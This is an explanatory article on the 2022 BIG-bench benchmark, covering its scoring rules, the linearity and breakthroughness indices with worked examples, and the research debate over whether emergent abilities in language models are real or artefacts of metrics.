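# BIG-bench's 2022 measurements of sudden and steady improvement in language models

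## What BIG-bench tested and how it scored answers

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It came out in June 2022 with scores for models of many sizes. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that scores rose smoothly on most tasks as the models grew, while on others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped.

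The published version has 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those authors. The tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, physics, social bias and software, among other subjects. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the organisers used ten criteria to choose them. For instance, a task had to make sense to people, and memorising the internet should not be enough to solve it. Models must find the winning move in a chess position in one task and name the film represented by a row of emojis in another. Older benchmarks tested narrower skills, and by 2022 models trained on internet text could do things nobody had set out to teach them, such as simple arithmetic.

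BIG-bench aimed both to measure what models could do at the time and to extrapolate "their future capabilities", as quoted in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023). The second aim explains why BIG-bench tested small, weak models alongside the best ones.

### Why test models of many sizes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it predicts what comes next by giving every possible token a probability. Its parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest GPT-3 model at 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.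 It lists the largest PaLM model at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly eight times the compute.

A scaling curve plots one model family's scores on one task against parameters or training compute. A family here means models of the same design trained at several sizes. Wei and colleagues note that the choice of axis matters little for most families, because developers mostly raised parameters and compute together. If the curve is regular, a developer can train a few small models and extend the curve to roughly predict how a much larger model will score.

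The thesis reports PaLM's scores at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so we can check how well the two smaller models' scores predict the largest model's. On a task called novel concepts, the scores are 46.9, 59.4 and 71.9. Each step multiplies the model's size by about eight and adds 12.5 points, so a straight-line forecast from the first two scores would have been within a point of the third. On a task about describing lines of code, the scores are 15.0, 26.7 and 90.0, while the same method forecasts about 39 for the largest model. On symbol interpretation, a task the thesis author contributed, PaLM scored 19.0, 19.9 and 21.9, when guessing among the five options gives 20. Three sizes show only a rough trend, and a PaLM model with 200 billion parameters might have shown a more gradual rise on the code task.

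Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In practice, they look for performance that stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it. BIG-bench used the term "breakthrough" behaviour and gave each task two indices, linearity for steady improvement and breakthroughness for sudden improvement.

### The models in the records

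BIG-bench keeps its results in a public repository, from which Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 records. Each record lists a model family, a model size, a task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and a score. They excluded some data, including subtasks with fewer than 100 examples and subtasks on which every model scored zero. The remaining data cover 51 models and 134 tasks, which divide into 313 subtasks. They count six model families because they treat BIG-G's two sampling settings as separate families.

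| Family | Developer | Release | Parameters | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-G (T=0 and T=1) | Google | June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion | 2.8 trillion tokens |
| BIG-G sparse | Google | June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion | 2.8 trillion tokens |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 780 billion tokens |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion tokens |
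| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion tokens |

T stands for temperature, a setting for how the model picks its words. At T=0 it always picks the token with the highest probability. At T=1 it draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The sparse version is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so it has more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model that uses the same compute. Coverage is uneven across model families. Gopher has few records, and Ye and colleagues dropped T0 and T5 because each had only 14 records.

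Later papers in the debate refer to LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, where readers might expect BIG-G. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a network trained to predict the next token on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, with 137 billion parameters in its largest version. Wei and colleagues plot BIG-bench scores for LaMDA models and list sizes from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, the same range as BIG-G. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that LaMDA's outputs are available through BIG-bench. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes BIG-G as "based on LaMDA", so the two are closely related, but that description doesn't establish that the LaMDA curves in the later papers are the BIG-G runs under another name.

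### From prompt to score

BIG-bench tests models without training them on the tasks. In few-shot prompting, the tester gives the model a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters don't change, so anything it learns about the task during the test comes from the prompt. The records that Ye and colleagues use have zero, one, two, three or five examples per prompt, and the BIG-bench curves in Wei and colleagues use two.

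In word unscrambling, for example, the model has to write its own answer. A prompt might show "tca" with the answer "cat" and "odgo" with the answer "good", then "ormf" with the answer left blank. A program compares the model's continuation with the stored target, such as "form", using exact string match, which gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. If "form" is the only stored target, "from" scores 0, just as "fomr" or nonsense would, even though it is an English word with the right letters. The task score is the average over all items, which is the share the model got exactly right. Blind guessing scores close to 0 because the model could write so many different strings.

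Wei and colleagues think exact match is the only sensible rule for word unscrambling, even though it looks harsh. The usual alternatives, such as BLEU and ROUGE, give partial credit for matching words, so they can't give partial credit to a one-word answer.

Multiple-choice tasks supply the possible answers, so the model does not have to write anything. BIG-bench's sports-understanding task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and sample items in *GFlowPO* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt writing, offer the options "plausible" and "implausible". *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (2023) uses the sentence "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" in a prompt for the same kind of question. Cazorla is a soccer player and touchdowns belong to American football, so the correct option is "implausible". The tester gives the model a few solved examples followed by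 this sentence, then reads the probability the model assigns to each option. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A model that knows nothing about sport will average about 0.5, which is the baseline for measuring improvement on a two-option task.

If a small model gives the correct answer, "implausible", a probability of 0.49 and a somewhat larger model gives it 0.51, the grade rises from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which BIG-bench also provides, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. With two options, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct answer, so lower is better.

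Cross-entropy loss applies to written answers as well. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct text, usually per token, and again lower is better. If the correct answer "form" is a single token and a model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). A bigger model that gives it 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6. Both models may still give another word a higher probability and output that instead, in which case both get an exact-match score of 0.

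BIG-bench specifies a preferred metric for each task. Schaeffer and colleagues count 39 of these metrics across the benchmark, but a few account for most of the results. When Ye and colleagues kept only the records scored by exact string match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum (which gives partial credit), they retained 93% of the records they had before that step.

Scores also depend on the prompt, so results from different kinds of prompt should not be plotted on the same curve. Each solved example in the Cazorla prompt includes a line of reasoning before the answer, saying who the athlete is and which sport the action belongs to. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. The plain few-shot prompts described above give only the examples and their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the largest PaLM model scored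 95.4% on sports understanding with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

### How well the models did in 2022

The models did poorly in absolute terms. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that BIG-G's average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks with three worked examples rose from nearly 33% at a few million parameters to around 42% at over a hundred billion. BIG-bench also rescaled the preferred metrics to compare tasks with different scoring rules. On the new scale, 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good performance, about what a human expert should reach. The best models averaged below 20 across all tasks, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024).

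These averages don't show how gains are spread across tasks. A model family can gain nine points overall because every task improved by nine points, or because a few tasks went from zero to nearly perfect while the rest stayed the same. Only the curves for individual tasks show which happened.

Human raters also worked on the tasks and were allowed to search the internet. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they evaluated all of the tasks, while the thesis gives the number as 24. The DeepLearning.AI article states that no model beat the best human on any task, but the thesis's table appears to contradict this. In that table, the largest PaLM model outscores the best rater on a test of social bias (96.3 to 88.4) and on translating an invented language (66.3 to 54.8). It also outscores the best rater on Persian reading comprehension, though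 the raters averaged 1.5 on that task and presumably did not read Persian.

### Harder successors

The 2022 scores are out of date, but researchers still study the shape of the curves and reuse the tasks. Later in 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues cut the collection down to 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules they used. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, with fewer than 103 examples, without human scores, or with a metric other than multiple choice or exact match, and then every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. A set chosen for difficulty does not represent the whole collection, and Ye and colleagues found that 16 tasks picked at random predicted a new model family's scores on the rest of BIG-bench about as well as BIG-Bench Hard did. GPT-4 later matched or beat the human raters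 on 17 of the 23 tasks. By February 2025 the best models were scoring above 90%, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a harder replacement for each task, with longer inputs, more steps of reasoning and less to gain from guessing. At its release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model built for reasoning scored 44.8%. The original tasks are still in use, but as easier questions. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues took their "standard" questions, including word unscrambling, from BIG-bench and their hard ones from other benchmarks.

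## How linearity and breakthroughness score a scaling curve

Testing several model families on more than 200 tasks produces hundreds of scaling curves. Linearity and breakthroughness each reduce a curve to one number, so researchers can rank tasks without looking at every plot. In BIG-bench's definitions, as quoted by Ye and colleagues, linearity is "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale", and breakthroughness is the extent to which a model can learn a task "only once the model grows beyond a critical scale".

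The account below follows three later papers that restate the formulas for linearity and breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues give only the formula for breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) and *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) give both.

### The two formulas

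Linearity and breakthroughness are calculated from one model family's scores on one task, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Both indices start from the overall change, which is the highest score minus the lowest. This change counts as negative if the lowest-scoring model is larger than the highest-scoring one, so a family that gets steadily worse with size has a negative index.

Next, both measures square each step, the change in score from one model to the next one up, so that rises and falls count alike. Linearity uses the mean of these squares. Breakthroughness uses their median, which is the middle value when they are in order, or the average of the two middle values if their number is even. The square root of the mean or median gives a typical step, and the index is the overall change divided by it.

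In symbols, with y₁ to yₙ for the sorted scores:

I = sign(arg max y − arg min y) × (max y − min y)

Linearity = I / √( mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² )

Breakthroughness = I / √( median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² )

Here arg max y and arg min y are the positions of the highest and lowest scores in the sorted list. Model sizes only determine the order of the scores and do not appear in the formulas.

### Worked examples

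The curves in this table are invented, with five models each and scores in percent.

| Curve | Scores, smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Jump to 50 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 50 | 2.1 | 48 |
| Jump to 12 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1, 12 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Erratic | 10, 30, 20, 40, 30 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In the steady rise, every step is 10 points, so the typical step is 10 by either average, and both indices are 40/10 = 4. In the jump to 50, the steps are 1, 1, 1 and 45, and their squares are 1, 1, 1 and 2,025. The median square is 1, so breakthroughness is 48/1 = 48. The mean square is 507 and its square root is about 22.5, so linearity is 48/22.5, or about 2.1.

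The choice of median matters because, with a mean, the one big step would inflate the typical step as well as the overall change, and the curve would score lower than the steady rise. The median stays at 1 however high the last model scores, so breakthroughness compares the whole rise with the small steps before the jump. In the jump to 12, those steps are only 0.1 points, and the index is 10/0.1 = 100.

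Linearity alone can't identify a jump. The erratic curve has a linearity of 1.9, close to the 2.0 and 2.1 of the two jumps, although its scores only bounce up and down on the way to a modest gain. Its breakthroughness is also 1.9. Low linearity with high breakthroughness therefore indicates a jump, while low values on both suggest noise.

Linearity also has a narrow range. For a family of n models whose scores never fall, it runs from √(n − 1), when the whole rise happens in one step, to n − 1, when all the steps are equal. For five models, the range is 2 to 4. Breakthroughness has no upper limit, since the typical step can be as close to zero as the test allows.

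### A high score does not mean a big improvement

The jump to 12 has about twice the breakthroughness of the jump to 50, although the second family gained nearly five times as many points. A model that gets 12% of answers right may be of little practical use. Both indices are ratios, so the height of the rise cancels out, and a small rise after a very flat stretch can outscore a large one. This affects any fixed cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues used a cut-off of 100, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci consider too strict in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Their counterexample has four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90. The median step is 10 and the overall change is 85, so the breakthroughness is only 8.5.

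The formula also has no baseline for guessing. Suppose a task asks for "yes" or "no" and scores answers by exact string match. Four small models that ramble instead of answering might score 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a larger model that always answers "yes" would score 50 if half the correct answers are "yes". Breakthroughness would be 49, even though the larger model would know nothing about the questions. This is not an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition, because the best score is no better than chance.

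Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they reset the last layers of a small language model, trained it further and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They did this 80 times with different random starting values. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some models scored near 0% because they did not follow the answer format, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore came from whether a model had learned the answer format.

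Breakthroughness is undefined for a curve that is completely flat except for one jump. If five models score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50, three of the four steps are zero, so the median step is zero and the formula divides by zero. Exact string match makes such curves likely, since small models often get nothing right. Anyone who ranks tasks by breakthroughness has to choose whether to drop these curves, put them at the top or add a small constant to the denominator, and the ranking depends on that choice.

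When a curve dips and recovers, a small change in one model's score can also flip the sign of breakthroughness, and with it whether the family appears to get better or worse with size. Scores of 30, 10, 12, 14 and 29, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, give a breakthroughness of about −1.9, because the smallest model has the highest score. If the largest model scores 31 instead of 29, breakthroughness becomes about +1.7.

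### The choice of models affects the score

A steady rise always scores one less than the number of models, so a family of five models gets 4 and a family of eleven gets 10, even if both improve in exactly the same way over the same range of sizes. Raw scores from families with different numbers of sizes are therefore not comparable. For example, a breakthroughness of 8 would be well above the steady value for the five-model family but below it for the eleven-model family.

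PaLM is an extreme case because it has only three sizes, and therefore two steps. The median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so linearity and breakthroughness are identical for PaLM, and neither can exceed 2. As a result, a task with a sharp rise can get a lower breakthroughness than one with a steady rise. Both indices are about 1.6 on describing lines of code, where PaLM's score rose sharply at the largest size, and 2 on novel concepts, where its score rose in equal steps.

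More models don't solve the problem if several of them fall within the jump. In the example that jumps to 50, replacing the fourth model with a slightly larger one that scores halfway up the jump gives scores of 2, 3, 4, 27 and 50. Two of the four steps are now large, so the typical step grows to about 16 and breakthroughness drops from 48 to 2.9, below the 4 of a steady rise. This happens even though the underlying ability is the same and only the developer's choice of model sizes has changed.

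Wide gaps between model sizes can raise breakthroughness even when improvement is steady. Suppose a family gains 3 points every time its size doubles, and its models have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 512 billion parameters. The scores might be 10, 13, 16, 19 and 37. The last step covers six doublings and adds 18 points, while each of the others adds 3, so breakthroughness is 27/3 = 9. Five models spread evenly over the same range on a logarithmic axis would score 4. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one reason a smooth improvement can look sudden.

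Real model families also have uneven size gaps, but the effect can be modest. Schaeffer and colleagues list four GPT-3 models that were available to outside users in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model is larger than the one before it, by factors of about 4, 5 and 26. If scores rose by the same number of points with every doubling in size, breakthroughness would be 3.8 for models of these sizes, compared with 3 for four evenly spaced models.

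Another approach includes model size in the calculation. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, fit a straight line to scores against the number of parameters and measure the scores' average distance from it. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, they call an ability emergent if this distance exceeds 0.10. They chose this threshold because it roughly separated the smooth and sudden curves they had generated. They studied CodeGen1-Multi, a family of code-writing models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, and thought four sizes were too few to judge a curve by eye.

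In O'Brien and colleagues' worked example, four models try to fix bugs in 100 pieces of code and score 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 by exact match. Breakthroughness is undefined here, while the line method sensibly classifies the result as not emergent. But the line method has a serious weakness. The largest model is so far from the others on the size axis that the line passes close to its score, whatever that score is. If the four models scored 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, their average distance from the line would be about 0.096, and the method would still classify the improvement as steady. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a classification applies only to the sizes tested, since a developer could always train another model in between.

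### Small tests and lucky training runs

Breakthroughness depends heavily on small differences between weak models, which are the hardest differences to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution, the smallest difference in score it can show, as 1 divided by the number of test items. The jump to 12 includes scores of 2.0 and 2.1, and telling them apart takes at least 1,000 questions. A test of that length gives a breakthroughness of 100. With 100 questions, the same models might score 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, which makes the index undefined. If the second model happened to get one more question right, the scores would be 2, 3, 2, 2 and 12, and the index would be 10.

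On multiple-choice tasks, the noise usually comes from guessing. A model that guesses among four options averages 25%, but its score on a 100-question test will typically be off by about 4 points. If four such models score 25, 29, 23 and 27, and a fifth, much better model scores 75, breakthroughness is about 10. With 10,000 questions, the typical error shrinks to about 0.4 points, so the scores might be 25.0, 25.4, 24.8, 25.2 and 75, and breakthroughness would be about 98. The longer test raises the index almost tenfold, although the models are equally good in both cases. Even the minimum of 100 examples that Ye and colleagues set to limit such noise is therefore low for this index.

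Training adds another source of luck. A model's parameters start at random values set by a number called the seed, and two runs with different seeds can end up with different abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. They repeated the training with 250 seeds at every model size and computed linearity and breakthroughness for each seed's curve. The seed with the highest breakthroughness produced a sudden jump and the seed with the highest linearity produced a gradual rise, although the data and training settings were the same.

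Runs of the same size fell into two groups, those that had learned to count to the longer lengths and those that had not, so a curve jumps when one model lands in the failing group and the next size up lands in the successful group. Zhao and colleagues note that using the same seed at two sizes doesn't make the starting values similar in any meaningful way, so each point on a curve is in effect a separate random draw. Their two examples are the extremes of 250 curves from very small models, so they show that luck can produce either shape, but not how often it did so in BIG-bench. Developers rarely train a large model many times at the same size because it costs too much, so a published curve usually has one run per size.

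Researchers have treated the two indices as a first filter. Xia and colleagues applied both to six of Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. They found the indices "not sufficient" for identifying the trends and also checked the curves by hand, classing 12 tasks as linear and 6 as breakthroughs. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise wrote that a high score "only suggests emergence", and added a second analysis based on tasks a researcher had labelled by hand.

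## Which tasks jumped, and how scoring rules shape the curves

According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, performance on BIG-bench tasks that rely on knowledge or memorisation tended to improve gradually as models grew. Sudden jumps occurred on tasks with several steps or parts, and on tasks with a brittle scoring rule, where a small change in the answer can move the score from 0 to 1.

In later papers, Ye and colleagues report that BIG-bench marked wikidata questions and linguistic mappings as highly linear, and Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, periodic elements and figure-of-speech detection as tasks with high breakthroughness.

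Modified arithmetic covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until 68 billion. The task fits the multi-step description, since multiplying two-digit numbers takes several smaller multiplications and a sum. The other two tasks fit it less well. Identifying a chemical element seems to take one memorised fact, and figure-of-speech detection is a multiple-choice task with no obvious sequence of steps. On those two, the scoring rule is a more likely cause of the jump than the number of steps.

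### Why long answers can turn a steady gain into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the effect with a simple mathematical model. They assume that the cross-entropy loss per token falls smoothly as the language models in a family get bigger. Their example is a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, but the explanation works for any smooth fall. The probability p that a model assigns to the correct token is e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls.

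Exact string match needs every token of the answer to be right. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. Token edit distance is a gentler score. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the target, and its average is about L(1 − p). The true figure is somewhat higher, because models sometimes write too many tokens or too few. For five-token answers, the two scores look like this:

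| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the average number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact match rises by only 0.2 points between the first two rows but by 42 points between the last two.

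Longer answers make the bend much sharper. If the rows were five models in order of size, their exact-match scores would have a breakthroughness of about 6, not far above the 4 of a steady rise. With 20-token answers, the first three models would score almost zero, the fourth 0.08%, and the fifth 12%, giving a breakthroughness of about 216.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Errors that come in clusters weaken the effect. A model that gets every digit right on half of the questions and every digit wrong on the rest has a p of 0.5 and an exact-match score of 50%, while the formula predicts 3%. Real models' errors probably fall somewhere between independent and fully clustered.

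The same reasoning can apply to steps that never appear in the answer. A model that gets each of five steps right 70% of the time will solve only 17% of the problems, even if the final answer is a single token. Wei and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it is a full explanation, since it doesn't explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps rises above chance.

Whether such a jump counts as real depends partly on what people need from the model. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares it to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post still rejects the conclusion that every emergent ability is a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require solving several problems together. For example,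 one wrong step in an engineer's five-step calculation gives the wrong load for a bridge.

Multiple-choice tasks can jump without any long answer or chain of steps, as in the earlier sports example.

### Small tests can hide weak abilities

A test with 100 questions measures accuracy in steps of one percentage point, so it cannot show an accuracy of 0.1%. A model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will get all 100 questions wrong with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about nine times in ten. When it does, the scaling curve will show it at zero, the same as a model that produces nonsense.

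Such a model may already be fairly good at parts of the task. If answers have five tokens and errors are independent, a model with 0.1% accuracy gets about one token in four right (p ≈ 0.25). About 125 of the 500 tokens in the 100 answers would then be correct, which a score that counts correct tokens would easily detect. With exact match, a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer would require about 3,000 questions.

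### The GPT-3 arithmetic test

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both ideas on the four GPT-3 models then open to outside users. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same answers twice, once by accuracy, which required the whole number to be right, and once by token edit distance.

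On answers of four or five digits, accuracy was near zero for the smaller models and then rose sharply. Edit distance on the same answers fell steadily as the models got larger. It was also roughly proportional to the length of the target, as L(1 − p) predicts.

A larger set of test questions then allowed accuracy to be measured more finely. All four models, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy shrank by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L predicts. This makes it hard to call the ability emergent, because Wei and colleagues' definition requires it to be absent in smaller models.

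Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. In their example, a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. Only one digit is wrong, so the edit distance is 1, but the answer is off by 7,000. An answer of 9719 would be off by only 5 but would score worse, with an edit distance of 2.

Wei defends exact match with a related argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary.

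These are good reasons not to judge arithmetic ability by edit distance. They are weaker objections to the claim that the models' outputs changed gradually, because that claim is about how many tokens were right, not the size of the numerical error. A more direct concern is that a model can reduce its edit distance just by learning to stop after the right number of digits, which has little to do with adding.

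Berti and colleagues also object to how the results with extra test data are plotted. The vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes a large jump, from below 10% to nearly 100%, look gentle. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a qualitative match between model and data, with no error bounds or statistical tests. The point about the axis is correct, but the p^L formula predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis too. The extra questions show that the small models could do a little arithmetic, but not that useful accuracy arrived gradually.

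### Looking for hidden progress in BIG-bench

Wei and colleagues had already looked for hidden progress on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. The model writes its answer in three of them (modified arithmetic, word unscrambling, and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet) and chooses from given options in the other three (logical arguments, sports understanding, and figure-of-speech detection). On all six, cross-entropy loss improved among the smaller models while their scores on exact match, BLEU or accuracy stayed near chance, so the smaller models were changing in ways those metrics did not detect.

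However, the loss did not always fall smoothly. On the three written tasks, it bends at what Wei and colleagues call an "elbow", at the model size where the headline score starts rising sharply. Wei singles out IPA transliteration, where the bend is large and hard to predict from the smaller models. The p^L argument assumes that p changes smoothly, so it can explain at most part of the jump on this task. Exact match or BLEU may exaggerate the change, but the model's probabilities were themselves shifting faster than before.

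On the multiple-choice tasks, a falling loss is weaker evidence that a model is learning the subject. Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell for both the right and wrong options, which they attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two questions, each with two options, and gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. Its average loss is about 2.3. A larger model that gives 0.5 both times has a loss of about 0.7, yet it doesn't favor the correct option on either question. In the LaMDA results, accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options diverged. One of the three tasks, logical arguments, has just 32 questions, so one lucky guess raises its score by about 3 percentage points.

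Xia and colleagues found a similar separation in the OPT models. They tracked it against perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. On their six breakthrough tasks, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen in the 30-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8. Accuracy rose steeply from there.

BIG-bench also tested each model at many points during training, which gave far more data than scoring only the finished models. In these results, accuracy on the breakthrough tasks grew gradually, although scores on individual tasks fluctuated a lot. Some of the suddenness in the original curves may therefore come from comparing only a few finished models.

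### Does partial credit remove the jump?

If exact-match scoring causes the jump, a metric that gives partial credit should smooth it out. Wei and colleagues checked this on modified arithmetic, IPA transliteration and periodic elements, using all the metrics BIG-bench provides for them, including BLEU and ROUGE. The jump appeared under every metric on all three tasks, so they concluded that exact-match scoring doesn't fully explain it.

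Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum are themselves sharp metrics. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU can penalize short answers even more. It takes the geometric mean of the match scores for runs of one, two, three and four words, so the whole score is zero if any of these is zero. A perfect three-word answer can score 0 because it contains no run of four words.

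Wei and colleagues left word unscrambling out of this check because its answers are single words. Two of the tasks they kept seem to have the same problem, since a sum is a single number and an element's name is usually a single word. IPA transliteration has longer answers, so it is a fairer test. It is also the task with the large bend in its loss, so it is the best candidate of the three for a jump that scoring alone did not create.

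### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Wei and colleagues also sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves, using their own definition of emergence. Deciding whether a score is near chance takes judgement, so two of the authors worked together and kept only the emergent labels on which they confidently agreed. Counting the entries in their published lists gives these totals:

| Label | Tasks | Examples |
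|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | Wikidata questions, linguistic mappings, general knowledge |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Modified arithmetic, figure-of-speech detection, Hindu knowledge |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | Describing lines of code, logic grid puzzles, naming films from emojis |
| Flat (no model above chance) | 45 | Multistep arithmetic, sudoku, symbol interpretation |
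| Other | 40 | Tasks with too few examples, or where larger models did worse |

About a third of the tasks were emergent. Wei and colleagues compared them using the keywords that each task's creators had given it, such as "common sense" or "multilingual", and found no clear trend by type of task. The keywords with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively few emergent tasks, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest known examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

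The "multi-step" keyword was among those with a large share of flat tasks, even though jumps often occur on tasks with several steps. These findings can both be true. Under the p^L formula, scores on tasks with many steps stay near zero until the model is very reliable at each step. Tasks like multistep arithmetic may not have jumped by 2022, in which case they could not count as emergent.

The arithmetic result also depends partly on how BIG-bench divides its tasks. Five of the 58 smooth entries are versions of the same simple arithmetic exercise. The general arithmetic task is listed under "other" because its jump came at only 1 billion parameters, too early for any of the emergent categories. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, so a few decisions like these can change the percentages considerably.

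The keywords describe a task's subject but not the length of its answers or how BIG-bench scores them, so they are a poor test of the scoring explanation. They are evidence against a simple split between memory and reasoning, as are some of the labels on individual tasks. For example, Hindu knowledge and general knowledge both appear to rely on remembered facts, but the first was emergent while the second improved smoothly.

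Scoring also can't explain why performance on the same task jumped at different model sizes in different model families. On 14 tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though both were bigger and had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest PaLM may have benefited from better training data, which included more code and more languages, and from design differences such as splitting numbers into single digits.

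But a jump in one model family can help predict a jump in another. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to fill in missing BIG-bench scores from the other records, and modified arithmetic was one of the tasks it predicted best. They think the network learned about the jump from other models, or from the same models with a different number of examples in the prompt.

The hand labels agree with the BIG-bench indices on four of the five tasks named at the start of this section. The exception is periodic elements, which has high breakthroughness but appears in Wei and colleagues' list of smoothly increasing tasks. Their paper is inconsistent about this task, since it also uses it as one of the three emergent tasks in the partial-credit check. Breakthroughness ignores the size of the gain, so a curve that looks like a gentle rise can still rank as a breakthrough.

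## How the measurements were used in the dispute over emergent abilities

BIG-bench supplied nearly half the entries in the best-known list of emergent abilities. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), Wei collected abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. Of these, 67 are BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled as emergent by hand, and 51 come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The other 19 are tasks from individual papers and prompting methods that work only in models above a certain size.

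Wei groups the BIG-bench tasks by the first model to beat chance on them. For 25 tasks, this was the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, the largest in its family, so the evidence for each of those jumps is a single point at the end of a curve.

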